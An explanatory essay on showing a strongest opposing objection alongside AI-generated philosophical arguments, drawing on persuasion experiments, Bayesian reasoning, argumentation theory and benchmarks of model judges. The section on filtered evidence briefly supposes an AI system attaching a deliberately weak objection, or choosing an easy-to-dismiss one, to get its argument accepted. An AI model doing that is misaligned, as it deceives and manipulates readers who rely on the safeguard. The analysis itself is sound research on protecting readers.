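# Pairing AI-generated arguments with the strongest opposing objection

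## What attaching an objection means and what it is for

A paired objection is an objection that an AI system shows together with an argument it has generated, as a fixed part of the output. Pairing is proposed because large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write a fluent case for almost any conclusion, true or false. People can usually check a result in mathematics or programming, but they rarely have anything to check a philosophical argument against, so a reader who finds a bad one convincing may never learn that it was bad. A strong objection gives that reader somewhere to start looking for the fault.

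Suppose a user asks whether anyone can know a moral view to be true, and the system answers with this argument:

1. For every moral view, some thoughtful people reject it.
2. If some thoughtful people reject a view, nobody can know that view to be true.
3. So nobody can know any moral view to be true.

The paired objection might be that some thoughtful people also reject the second premise, so by its own standard nobody can know that it is true.

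### The trouble with checking philosophy

Even a model trained to be honest and helpful may settle on a mistaken ethical principle and defend it well. Ordinary training could make this problem worse. If philosophers grade a model's arguments and the developer rewards the highest grades, the model learns to write what philosophers find convincing. What they find convincing matches what is correct only to the extent that they can tell a correct argument from a merely convincing one.

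In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Joe Carlsmith expects AI systems to get philosophical questions wrong and to lead people into the same mistakes. He works at the AI company Anthropic but is writing for himself. He does not think most of these mistakes would be disasters, since people already live with plenty of philosophical errors. The grave ones put civilisation on a wrong path for good, for instance when a bad answer about ethics or policy becomes permanent before anyone corrects it. He also suggests that philosophy may be harder to evaluate than other speculative work. Nobody can check a long-range forecast today, but people can grade older or shorter-range forecasts in the meantime. Ethics has no such substitute, because philosophers could come to agree and still be wrong.

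Experiments on questions with known answers show how much feedback matters. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people two-option puzzles about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then let them discuss five of them with an adviser instructed to argue for a particular answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed consistently accurate AI advisers 67% of the time and consistently inaccurate ones 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the inaccurate advisers persuaded participants 48% of the time and the accurate ones 38%. The puzzles were hard (in the first experiment, people working unaided got about half right, no better than guessing), so participants had little knowledge of their own with which to judge the advice. Many people are in a similar position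 in philosophy, where they never get such feedback.

On a more hopeful view, judging an argument is easier than judging its conclusion. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) call questions "conceptual" when they have no accessible true answer and no agreed method for finding one, but debate can still make progress on them. Their example is utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that produces the most good overall. It is hard to say whether utilitarianism is the best moral theory, but much easier to say that an objection about infinite amounts of good fails if the utilitarian has restricted the theory to finite cases. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog makes the related claim that people can generally recognise better philosophy than they can produce.

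The safeguard relies on this gap. A reader who would never have thought of the objection to premise 2 may still see its force after reading it. But the support for the gap is informal. Cooper and colleagues concede that a theoretical justification is hard to give, and instead point out that philosophers on opposing sides often agree on which arguments are important. Their raters also spent roughly 5 to 15 minutes on each short argument and critique, which is probably longer than most readers would spend on a chatbot's answer.

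### How persuasive current systems are

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the first three of its four studies, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position on a 100-point scale, discussed it with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. Across the first two studies, the AI systems moved opinion by about 14 points more than a chat on a neutral topic did. They moved it 6 points more than debaters of world-championship standard did, and about 4 points more after the debaters had practised with a coaching tool. In the fourth study, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to an AI system raised donations by 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised them by about 7 pence.

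The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the number of factual claims they make. An unconstrained system made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the systems down and shortened their messages to match the debaters, that number fell to about 12 and the systems lost their lead over the coached debaters. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners were poor at noticing inaccuracy, as the share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the other party had lied or made things up.

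These results concern policy. The AI advantage may be smaller in philosophy, because a three-line argument about moral knowledge contains hardly any checkable facts. The effects also faded. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, a shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9.

Truth may have little natural advantage in such contests. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) gives the reasoning on both sides: true claims have more and better evidence behind them, but a system arguing for a falsehood can invent whatever would be most convincing. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, AI advisers won people over in 82% of the final conversations when they argued for the false answer and in 76% when they argued for the true one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across all their experiments, truth had an advantage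 only among people who were already very confident. True claims have even less support to draw on in philosophy, because ordinary evidence seldom settles questions there.

### What makes an argument sound

An argument is valid if the truth of its premises would guarantee the truth of its conclusion. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are in fact true. The argument about moral knowledge is valid: anyone who grants both premises has to grant the conclusion. If it is unsound, then, a premise is at fault, and the objection directs the reader to the second. (A defender has replies, for instance that a principle can be true although nobody knows it.)

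An unsound argument may still have a true conclusion. For example, premise 2 could be false and moral knowledge could still be impossible for a different reason. A successful objection therefore removes one reason to believe the conclusion but does not show that the conclusion is false.

### The design choices

"Attach an objection" leaves several things open, including what the objection should attack. It can attack a premise, as in the example. It can also attack the inference. If premise 1 means that *some* thoughtful people reject each moral view, but premise 2 is plausible only for views that *most* thoughtful people reject, the conclusion does not follow. Or the objection can attack the conclusion directly: surely people know that it is wrong to torture a child for fun, so something in the argument must be false. This kind of objection can be powerful, but it does not identify the mistake.

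Computational argumentation, a branch of AI that represents reasoning as a network of claims, formalizes these distinctions. In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026), every claim has a starting weight between 0 and 1, and so does every link by which one claim supports or attacks another. An objection to a premise becomes a new claim that attacks the premise and lowers its final strength. A reader who doubts an inference can instead reduce the weight of the link. The output ranks rival hypotheses by strength, which is useful for a doctor choosing between treatments but does not show that an argument is sound.

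"Strongest" also needs a definition. Cooper and colleagues rate a critique on, among other things, its centrality (how much the point under attack matters to the position), its strength (how well the attack succeeds) and its correctness (whether its own claims are true). In one of their examples, two critiques that would look almost alike to a hurried reader get very different overall scores. The argument being critiqued is meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; so Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters scored it between 0 and 0.05 out of 1, since that premise only reports what somebody believes. The other critique, which scored between 0.95 and 1, is that the hidden "ought" is in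 the second premise, because it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do.

So it matters whether the objection comes from the same model, a second model, or a human expert. Models make mistakes here as well. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models produce counterexamples to proposed definitions of concepts, and expert humans judged many of them invalid. A model acting as judge accepted about twice as many as the humans did, so a second model may be a lenient filter. Carlsmith also observes that an advanced AI system may be able to predict which answer each way of presenting a question will produce. The choice of objection is part of the presentation, so a system that writes both the argument and the objection could steer readers by picking an objection that is easy to dismiss.

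Next, the designer must decide whether the argument's author may reply to the objection. An argument alone is a one-sided message. Adding an objection makes it a two-sided message, without refutation if the objection goes unanswered and with refutation if the author replies. Persuasion researchers have studied how these two kinds of two-sided message differ in their effect on belief.

The objection can appear with the argument or only after the reader has formed a first opinion, and it can appear every time or only when it seems necessary. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes showing "counter-explanations", reasons why an AI prediction might be wrong, when the user's trust is high, on the hypothesis that this will prevent more bad decisions than it causes. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) describes a system that displays evidence for and against an option only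 when the user asks for it. A paired objection in the strict sense always appears, which protects readers who would not think to ask for it, but readers may also learn to skip it.

Last, the system may or may not add its own verdict. The case for leaving it out comes from "evaluative AI", an idea Tim Miller introduces in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). Most decision aids recommend an answer and then explain it, so the explanation is in effect an argument for that answer. Miller would instead have the system give evidence for and against whichever hypothesis the user wants to examine. For a skin lesion, the display might list its colour and bleeding as evidence for one type of cancer, and its asymmetry and itchiness as evidence against. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which the best decisions came from those who jumped to a diagnosis and then looked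 for evidence against it. Those who fixed on a first diagnosis did poorly, and those who kept an open mind did not do much better. A paired objection supplies such evidence, but the trainees had to find it themselves, and the searching may have been what helped.

### Better judgement or just more doubt

Over-reliance means following AI advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. *Show me the evidence* (2026) divides most remedies for over-reliance into two groups: some encourage users to weigh the evidence for themselves, and others help them understand how reliable the system is. Pairing an argument with an objection belongs in the first group. Any remedy for over-reliance can also lead people to reject good advice. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested a display of evidence for and against each hypothesis. People decided more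 accurately and relied less on the system than they did with a recommendation, but under-reliance rose slightly.

The quantity that captures both errors is discrimination, which is how much more often a person accepts good arguments or advice than bad:

discrimination = (share of good arguments accepted) − (share of bad arguments accepted)

Discrimination is the percentage of sound arguments a reader accepts minus the percentage of unsound ones. For advice, this equals 1 minus the rate of under-reliance minus the rate of over-reliance. A reader who accepts 80% of sound arguments and 60% of unsound ones has a discrimination of 20 points. If paired objections lower these figures to 60% and 40%, the reader is more sceptical, but discrimination is still 20 points. If they lower them to 75% and 35%, discrimination doubles to 40 points.

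Accuracy alone can hide the difference. In the first change, the reader's acceptance rate falls from 80% to 60% for sound arguments and from 60% to 40% for unsound ones. With equal numbers of sound and unsound arguments, the reader judges 60% of them correctly both before and after. With four unsound arguments for every sound one, accuracy rises from 48% to 60% only because the reader doubts everything more. Almost any warning will therefore seem to help in an experiment where most of the advice is bad.

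A second difficulty is that most experiments score only whether the participant ended up with the correct option, so they treat sound and unsound arguments for a true conclusion alike. Jones and colleagues reproduce a conversation in which a human adviser defends the correct answer with mistaken reasoning and persuades the participant. The usual scoring counts that as a success. If an objection had exposed the mistake and the participant had then gone back to the wrong answer, the same scoring would have counted the objection as harmful.

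Fewer experiments examine the reasoning itself. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) compared deceptive explanations that, if true, would guarantee the AI system's classification of a news headline with deceptive explanations that would not. Participants believed false headlines less when the explanation would not guarantee the classification, but the difference was not significant for true headlines. Apparently, people can sometimes notice when a conclusion does not follow from the reason given. In the argument about moral knowledge, the conclusion does follow, so the reader has to judge whether a general principle about knowledge is true.

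## What an objection can tell a reader, in theory

If a system attaches an objection to every argument it writes, sound or unsound, the presence of an objection is no evidence that the argument is flawed. The objection's strength can be evidence if the system finds strong objections more often for unsound arguments than for sound ones.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and the risks of AI, gives a simple case of the same problem in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007). A coin comes up heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and both are equally likely at the outset. Somebody flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If the speaker picked those three flips before looking at them, the report favours the heads-biased coin by eight to one. If the speaker reported every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the report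 favours the tails-biased coin by sixteen to one. The listener can't interpret the report without knowing how the speaker chose what to include.

When a model is instructed to object, the fact that it objects is evidence only of the instruction, just as the hired arguer's conclusion in Yudkowsky's earlier essay *The Bottom Line* is evidence only of who paid him. The quality of the objection can still be evidence of whether it is right, because a good case is usually harder to make for a false claim than for a true one.

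### How far strength should move the reader

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Written with odds, it is:

odds that the argument is sound = prior odds × P(strength | sound) / P(strength | unsound)

The prior odds are the odds before the reader sees the objection. P(strength | sound) is how often an objection of that apparent strength turns up when the argument is sound, and P(strength | unsound) is how often it turns up when the argument is unsound.

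In an invented example, a reader thinks that 70% of a system's arguments are sound, so the prior odds that an argument is sound are 70 to 30, or about 2.33. The system produces strong-looking objections to 90% of unsound arguments and 60% of sound ones, and weak-looking objections to the rest.

- After a strong-looking objection, the odds are 2.33 × 0.6/0.9 = 1.56, a probability of about 61%.
- After a weak-looking objection, the odds are 2.33 × 0.4/0.1 = 9.33, a probability of about 90%.

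A weak-looking objection raises the reader's confidence more than twice as much as a strong-looking one lowers it, because the system rarely fails to find a strong-looking objection to an unsound argument. Averaged over all the objections, the reader's confidence stays at 70%, as it should when 70% of the arguments are sound. If the reader loses confidence after strong-looking objections but gains none after weak-looking ones, average confidence drops to about 64%, although the arguments are no worse. This is one way paired objections could make people doubt everything more.

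If the system's objections all look strong, or all look weak, the two probabilities in the fraction are equal and the reader learns nothing. A more eloquent model could therefore write less informative objections, if its eloquence improves objections to sound arguments as much as objections to unsound ones.

How much an objection tells the reader also depends on how hard the system searched for it. *Biased information as anti-information* (2012), a set of informal notes by the writer Gwern, illustrates this with a small calculation. An advocate's arguments vary in quality and are slightly better on average if the claim is true. The advocate presents the best four, all a little above average. Those four favour the claim by 1.29 to 1 if they were chosen from six, but count against it by 2.5 to 1 if they were chosen from ten, because ten attempts should have produced something better. For a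 paired objection, the claim is that the argument is unsound, so a middling objection should worry the reader more if it came from a quick attempt than if it was the best result of a long search.

This inference assumes that the search for objections was competent and honest. In the comments under Yudkowsky's essay, one reader asks whether a weak case shows that no good one exists or only that the arguer couldn't find one. Another points out that a clever arguer might make a bad case on purpose. An AI system could do this to get its argument accepted, by attaching a weak objection so that the reader concludes nothing better was available. This would work best on readers who reason carefully about what a weak objection implies.

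Many people do reason this way, at least in a simple game. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, had 723 people play the "Stick Contest". Two contestants see five sticks, each 1 to 9 inches long, that are hidden from a judge. One contestant earns a reward if the judge decides the sticks average more than 5 inches, the other if the judge decides they average less, and each may reveal one stick. By itself, a 6-inch stick is mild evidence that the average is above 5 inches. But if the contestant who wants a higher average would have shown the longest stick, the other four are no longer than 6 inches, and the average is more likely to be below 5.

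Participants first predicted which sticks the contestants would show, and then played the judge. Two-thirds of them expected contestants to lead with their strongest evidence. When these participants saw a weak first stick, their average rating moved against the contestant who had shown it, to 35 on a scale where 50 was neutral. The remaining third stayed at 50. If the result carries over to arguments, a weak objection will reassure only readers who believe it is the best the system could find. Barnett and colleagues did not assign people to these expectations, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as attentiveness. People also disagree more about the strength of an argument than about the length of a stick, which they can see.

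### When pairing raises accuracy

Suppose that readers simply accept or reject each argument, and that accuracy is the percentage they judge correctly. Let p be the share of the AI's arguments that are right, which here means sound. Let G be the accuracy that readers gain from paired objections when the AI is wrong, and L the accuracy they lose when it is right. Then:

change in accuracy = (1 − p) × G − p × L

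This is positive when G is greater than p × (G + L), so pairing helps if

p < G/(G + L)

If objections make readers reject sound and unsound arguments equally often, G equals L and the break-even point is 50%. If G is three times L, pairing helps as long as the AI is right less than 75% of the time. Experiments with AI advice can measure both G and L.

Discrimination changes by G − L, whatever the value of p, so it can rise while accuracy falls. A reader might accept every argument when there are no objections, but reject every argument that comes with a strong-looking one. With the figures from the example above, adding objections makes this reader reject 90% of unsound arguments (G = 90 points) and 60% of sound ones (L = 60 points). Discrimination rises from 0 to 30 points, but accuracy falls from 70% to 55% because 70% of the arguments are sound, which is above the break-even point of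 90/150, or 60%.

The reader errs by rejecting arguments that are still 61% likely to be sound. Someone who followed Bayes' rule and wanted only to be right as often as possible would still accept them, but with less confidence. Their accuracy would stay at 70% because the objections would never change a decision. In general, extra information cannot lower the expected accuracy of someone who uses it perfectly, so any loss of accuracy comes from readers giving objections the wrong weight.

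The two kinds of error may not be equally bad. If accepting an unsound argument costs C₁ and rejecting a sound one costs C₂, pairing is worthwhile when

p < (G × C₁)/(G × C₁ + L × C₂)

If accepting an unsound argument is twice as harmful, the break-even point in the example rises from 60% to 75%. Rejecting every argument that has a strong-looking objection is then the better policy, even though a reader who follows it is wrong more often. Carlsmith's concern about philosophical mistakes that become permanent is a reason to set C₁ high. C₂ might also be high if, for instance, the rejected argument correctly showed that some common practice was a grave wrong.

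As AI systems improve, p rises, and the formula implies that pairing may then start to do harm unless the objections improve too. In philosophy, nobody knows what p is, so a developer would have to guess.

### Stopping after one objection

A strong objection may have an even stronger reply. In *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995), the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung set out to formalise the old saying that whoever has the last word laughs best. His framework represents only which arguments attack which others, not what they are about. A set of arguments defends an argument if it attacks everything that attacks that argument. A sceptical reasoner starts by accepting every argument that nothing attacks, then adds every argument that the accepted ones defend, and repeats this until there is nothing left to add. Dung calls the result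 the grounded extension.

The argument about moral knowledge can serve as an example, with two further moves:

- **A:** The original argument, that nobody can know any moral view to be true because thoughtful people reject every one.
- **B:** Some thoughtful people also reject premise 2 of that argument, so by its own standard nobody can know it.
- **C:** Premise 2 covers only moral views, and it is not itself a moral view.
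- **D:** That restriction is unmotivated. If disagreement rules out knowledge in ethics, it should do so in the rest of philosophy as well.

B attacks A, C attacks B, and D attacks C. The verdict on A flips at every step:

| Moves made so far | What the sceptical reasoner accepts | Verdict on A |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | accepted |
| A, B | B | rejected |
| A, B, C | A and C | accepted |
| A, B, C, D | B and D | rejected |

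If a reader treats an unanswered objection as decisive, the format of the display determines their verdict, whatever the argument and objection say. When the display always stops after one objection, this reader will reject every argument the system produces. When it always includes one reply from the argument's author, the same reader will accept every argument.

Longer exchanges do not remove the problem. A defender of A could also reply to B that a principle may be true even if nobody knows it. If nothing attacks this reply, A returns to the accepted set even though D still defeats C. The outcome therefore depends on which arguments someone thought of. Debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge, lets each side respond to the other, but it also has to stop at some point.

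The kind of objection also matters. B attacks A, but A does not attack B. An objection to A's conclusion is also attacked by A. If people know that it is wrong to torture a child for fun, A's conclusion is false, and if A's conclusion is true, they do not know this. Dung discusses a standard example of this pattern, in which one argument concludes that Nixon was a pacifist because he was a Quaker, and another that he was not a pacifist because he was a Republican. The grounded extension is then empty, so the sceptical reasoner accepts neither side. A reader who sees an argument next to an equally plausible case against its conclusion likewise has a reason to suspend judgement.

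Dung's framework exaggerates the effect of a single objection because it treats every attack as successful. In weighted versions, such as the one Yin and colleagues use, a weak attack lowers an argument's strength only slightly, but somebody has to supply the weights. Similarly, a reader applying Bayes' rule has to judge how strong the objection remains after the best reply to it, and has to imagine that reply if shown only the objection.

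### Whether readers can judge strength

The calculations so far assume that the reader judges the strength of each objection correctly. Suppose the reader in the first example mistakes strong objections for weak ones three times in ten, and weak ones for strong ones just as often. An objection that looks strong to this reader should then lower the probability that the argument is sound to 66% rather than 61%, and one that looks weak should raise it to 76% rather than 90%.

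*Why do humans reason?* (Mercier and Sperber, 2011) argues that reasoning evolved mainly to help people persuade one another and evaluate other people's arguments. Because speakers benefit from convincing others, they look for reasons on their own side and settle for poor ones. Listeners are more demanding, since they benefit from accepting good arguments and rejecting bad ones. If this is right, people should judge other people's arguments better than their own. It would also explain why people seldom think of objections to their own views but quickly find objections to somebody else's. The theory gives some reason to expect paired objections to help, because they supply what a reader who already agrees with an argument is unlikely to look for.

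Some of the evidence comes from the Wason selection task, a puzzle in which people choose which cards to turn over to test an if-then rule. About 10% of people solve it alone, but in the group experiments that Mercier and Sperber cite, 80% of answers were correct. Transcripts show that most members changed their minds only after the others had thoroughly convinced them that their first answer was wrong. Motivation also matters. In a 1979 experiment, strong arguments for a new university exam influenced students much more than weak ones when the students would have to take the exam themselves.

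In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016), Trouche, Johansson and colleagues tested the theory more directly by getting people to evaluate their own arguments without realising it. In the first experiment, 237 people solved five logic puzzles and gave a reason for each answer. They then saw answers and reasons that supposedly came from other participants, and could change their minds. For one puzzle, the experimenters presented the participant's own answer and reason as somebody else's, and attributed a different answer to the participant.

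Of those who didn't notice the switch, 56% rejected their own argument. They accepted 59% of their arguments for valid answers and 34% of those for invalid ones, a discrimination of 25 points. People can evidently do better than chance at judging arguments they believe to be someone else's, but they still rejected 41% of the good ones.

About half the participants said they had noticed the switch, and the analysis excluded them. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* points out that these participants tended to have done well on the puzzles, so some of those who remained may have been paying little attention. Trouche and colleagues also stress that when people agree with a conclusion, they check the argument for it only superficially and are worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. In the experiment, participants always faced an argument against the answer they believed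 was theirs.

When an argument is paired with an objection, readers who like the argument's conclusion will probably judge the objection harshly and the argument leniently, and those who dislike it will probably do the reverse. The objection could then leave both groups more confident in what they already believed. Readers with no firm view may benefit most.

One direct criticism of the theory is that "evaluating an argument" covers two skills, following its structure and assessing its content, and that success in one experiment may show only one of them. People's ability to spot bad arguments also varies with the kind of mistake. In *Susceptibility to poor arguments*, participants found personal attacks the easiest of five fallacies to recognise as weak. They had the most trouble with slippery slopes and appeals to ignorance, which treat a claim as true because nobody has disproved it. The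 study also found "mysided" thinking, a tendency to judge arguments for one's own side less critically, although it was weaker in people who were better at evaluating scientific evidence.

Mercier and Sperber (2019) report an experiment that gave people equally strong arguments from sources they highly trusted or highly distrusted. Their trust in the source did not seem to affect how they evaluated the arguments. If this also holds for AI systems, readers might judge an objection on its merits even if they distrust the system that wrote it.

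The best evidence for the theory comes from group discussions of puzzles with a demonstrably correct answer, where one person who sees the solution can show it to the rest. *Natural born arguers*, a summary of the theory for teachers, credits the good results to group discussion under certain conditions and describes solitary reasoning as biased and lazy. Someone reading a paired objection is usually alone and can't ask its author to explain it or defend it against a reply. In philosophy, there may also be no way to make the correct answer obvious to everyone.

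## Tests of how well models find and rank objections

A reader can weigh only the objection that the system shows, so a lot depends on how the system finds and chooses it. A simple procedure would be:

1. List the argument's premises and conclusion, including any premise that the author left unstated.
2. Write several candidate objections to each premise, to the inference and to the conclusion.
3. Rank the candidates.
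4. Starting from the top, check that each candidate attacks something the argument really claims, and look up any facts it cites. Discard the ones that fail.
5. Show the first candidate that passes. If none does, tell the reader that the search found no good objection.

Step 1 is easy for the argument about moral knowledge because its premises are already numbered. Most arguments are in ordinary prose, and if the system misstates a premise, every objection to it will target a claim the argument doesn't make. There is little evidence on how accurately models state the premises of ethical arguments. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) observe in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* that most evaluations of AI moral reasoning measure what a model values, and far fewer measure whether it can reason from premises to a verdict and lay out the steps in between.

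For step 2, the designer can give the model several roles. *Toward Reasonable Parrots* (Musi, Kokciyan and colleagues, 2025) proposes separate roles for questioning starting points, rebutting or undermining arguments, offering alternative perspectives, and pointing out fallacies. *Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (Suh, Alperin and colleagues, 2025) lists prompts for challenging an AI system's explanations, such as asking when an explanation might be unreliable. Both are position papers, and neither tests whether its prompts produce better objections.

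### Three meanings of "strongest"

The strongest objection could be the most persuasive, the most damaging if true, or the most likely to be correct. For the argument about moral knowledge, these could be three different objections:

- The most persuasive might be that premise 2 must be false, because we know that the Earth is round although some people reject this. It is quick and vivid, but premise 2 is about views that *thoughtful* people reject, and flat-earthers may not qualify.
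- The most damaging if true might be that someone with good enough evidence can know a thing even when other thoughtful people reject it. That would make premise 2 false and the argument unsound, but philosophers disagree about whether it is true.
- The most likely to be correct might be that the argument gives no evidence for premise 1. It plainly gives none, but a defender could simply limit the argument to moral views that thoughtful people are known to reject, such as views about abortion.

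Cooper and colleagues describe a similar trade-off among objections to utilitarianism. One objection uses cases like the trolley problem, where people's moral intuitions seem to depend on more than consequences. This objection is central to the theory but always relies on intuition. The objection about infinite amounts of good is less central but easier to make watertight.

Persuasiveness is a poor way for a safeguard to rank objections, because a fluent model can also write persuasive objections to sound arguments. A better score is the chance that an objection is correct multiplied by the damage it would do if correct. If the second objection above has a 50% chance of being correct and would destroy the argument, it scores 0.5. If the third is certainly correct but would do a tenth of the damage, it scores 0.1.

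### Ranking by comparison

A judge who can't put a number on an objection may still be able to say which of two is better. The Bradley–Terry model turns such comparisons into scores. Each objection has a positive score s, and the probability that objection i beats objection j is:

P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

A computer looks for the scores that make the recorded results most probable. Suppose objection A beats B in three comparisons out of four, and B beats C in three out of four. Scores of 9, 3 and 1 fit these results exactly, and they predict that A would beat C nine times out of ten, although nobody has compared the two. Not having to compare every pair saves a lot of work, since 5,000 arguments form about 12.5 million pairs.

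In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) generated 5,000 arguments and ranked them in this way, with three language models as judges. They checked one judge, GPT-5-mini, against 288 people, using 50 pairs of arguments for banning single-use plastics. Each person picked the better argument in ten of the pairs. The model agreed with the majority 72% of the time. Any two people agreed with each other 56% of the time, only slightly more than the 50% expected from guessing.

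Bradley–Terry scores are also only relative. The best of ten bad objections still ranks first, so the system can't use the ranking to decide when to report that it found nothing good. Model judges are also known to rate longer texts higher, so Bamberger and colleagues matched arguments by length in some comparisons.

### How far model judges agree with people

de Wynter and Yuan (2025), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, report near-chance agreement between models and people. They collected 51 debates, most of them between a person and an AI system. Five professional annotators rated the arguments on matters such as whether the reasons were relevant and how convincing the argument was, and then named a winner. Four models did the same.

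De Wynter and Yuan measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Raw percentages can mislead because a model that always gives the most common rating will often be right by luck. The results were more mixed than the summary suggests, with kappa ranging from 0 to 0.6. The highest values came from GPT-4o when it rated whether an argument's reasons were consistent and relevant. The annotators' agreement with each other was 0.86 on the qualities of arguments but only 0.41 on who had won. The models were also less consistent than the annotators. On average, the winner they named was the side whose arguments they had scored higher in 55% of cases, compared with 73% for the annotators.

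A model can disagree with people without being wrong. *BriefMe* (2025), a benchmark about legal briefs, included a second round of marking to assess the ratings given by a model judge and by human experts. For summaries of arguments, the model judge's ratings received an average mark of 4.6, while the human experts' ratings received between 2.4 and 4.2.

More recent models can rank philosophical objections better than chance. In 2025, Cooper and colleagues asked models to rate critiques of the same position. They measured how often the models put two critiques in the wrong order, giving more weight to pairs that experts had scored far apart. GPT-5 had an error of 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random guessing, while the weakest models did no better than guessing. Letting models reason at length before answering made little difference.

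By August 2026 the dataset had grown to 1,461 objections to 560 positions, according to *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026). The research organisation Epoch AI explains that a model's score is now the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Because the experts sometimes disagree, even an ideal judge would probably score only about 85. The best models still score well below that, but Cooper and colleagues loosely expect them to start approaching it in about a year.

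These experts apparently agree with one another much more than the readers of arguments about plastics did. One likely reason is that they rate specific qualities using a detailed rubric, instead of saying which text they find more convincing. But one researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all the objections, so a high score mainly shows that a model's judgements match those of a very small group.

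A rubric can also supply the absolute score that Bradley–Terry lacks. Cooper and colleagues give a model the rubric, some objections to a position and experts' ratings of those objections, then ask it to rate a new objection to the same position. They report that the model's ratings are fairly accurate. A chatbot would have no expert-rated objections to the argument it has just written, so its ratings might be worse.

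Models could also do well by recognising style. In the 2025 version of the dataset, long critiques written by the researchers were almost always strong, and model-written critiques were disproportionately weak. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports that training a model on the expert ratings improved its judgement of new critiques. The model kept its advantage when the critiques had been rewritten, so style cannot explain the whole improvement. Most of the gain came from judging low-quality critiques, which would help a system discard bad candidates more than it would help it choose the best of several good ones.

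### New points and better phrasing

One objection can beat another by raising a point the other missed or by making the same point more convincingly. Suttle and Lillis (2026) draw this distinction between legal advocates in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*. Only a new point gives the judge something more to consider, which can improve the decision.

Suttle and Lillis took 15 appeal cases that had divided human judges, had four models write arguments for both sides, and asked 20 models or model versions to decide. The strongest advocate beat the weakest in 63% to 90% of trials, depending on which model was judging. To find out why, Suttle and Lillis gave some advocates a summary of the arguments that lawyers had made in the real case. If weak advocates lose because they miss good points, the summary should help them.

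The summary helped a little. When a model with the summary argued against a copy of itself without it, the model with the summary won more often in all eight match-ups, between 51% and 68% of the time. Only one of these differences was statistically significant on its own, and the benefit was larger for GPT-4o, the weaker advocate. New points therefore seem to matter, but it is unclear how much of the remaining gap comes from phrasing, because the advocates may have thought of most of the points without help or used the summary badly.

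A ranking based on wins rewards both kinds of advantage. A designer could reduce the effect of phrasing by having one model rewrite all the candidates in the same plain style and at the same length before comparing them.

When Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the two sides, between 11% and 58% of verdicts changed, depending on the judge. A system that ranks objections should therefore compare each pair in both orders and count the result as a tie if the winner changes.

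Human experts were hardly a more reliable standard, as two law graduates who compared 180 pairs of arguments agreed on only 100. Like the model judges, both rated GPT-5.1's arguments highest. But the model judges consistently rated GPT-4o's the least persuasive, while neither graduate ranked them last.

### Objections written by models and by people

*Counterspeech for Mitigating the Influence of Media Bias* (2025) compared human and model-written replies to harmful comments. The model-written replies were more argumentative and less toxic but less varied, and they seldom used humour, sarcasm or counter-questions. When asked to imagine that they had written the comment, 77.4% of evaluators said the model's reply would convince them more easily. The model-written replies were more than twice as long, which may explain some of the preference.

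In *ArgBench* (2026), people rated counterarguments that four fairly small models wrote to 50 posts from ChangeMyView, a forum where users invite others to change their minds. The models were slightly better at opposing a post than at giving a well-reasoned case against it. This matches Drucker and Mahowald's result in philosophy, where human experts rejected many of the counterexamples that models produced.

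Cooper and colleagues deliberately included model-written critiques on which the best model judges disagreed, and some that those judges had wrongly rated highly. Their dataset therefore contains a larger share of misleading critiques than a model would normally write, so it doesn't show how often a typical model-written objection is worse than a human one.

### Straw men, invented evidence and stock objections

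Human raters scored one critique of Aunt Dahlia's argument near zero. The critique comes close to a straw man, an attack on something the argument doesn't say, because it mistakes a report of her belief for a moral claim. Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 out of 1 and praised it for spotting a hidden "ought". A system that used Claude Opus 4 to rank critiques could easily have shown this one to readers. Cooper and colleagues found that worked examples made a model reason more thoroughly, which prevented some but not all mistakes of this kind.

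An objection can rank highly on invented evidence if nobody checks it. Bamberger and colleagues acknowledge that their system has no access to outside sources and so can't check whether its claims are made up. In philosophy, a model might invent a quotation or credit someone with a view they never held. One remedy is to supply the model with sources. The models in *ArgBench* received supporting information from Wikipedia, but the human raters scored their counterarguments for reasoning, opposition and relevance, not accuracy, so the ratings don't show whether the sources prevented invention.

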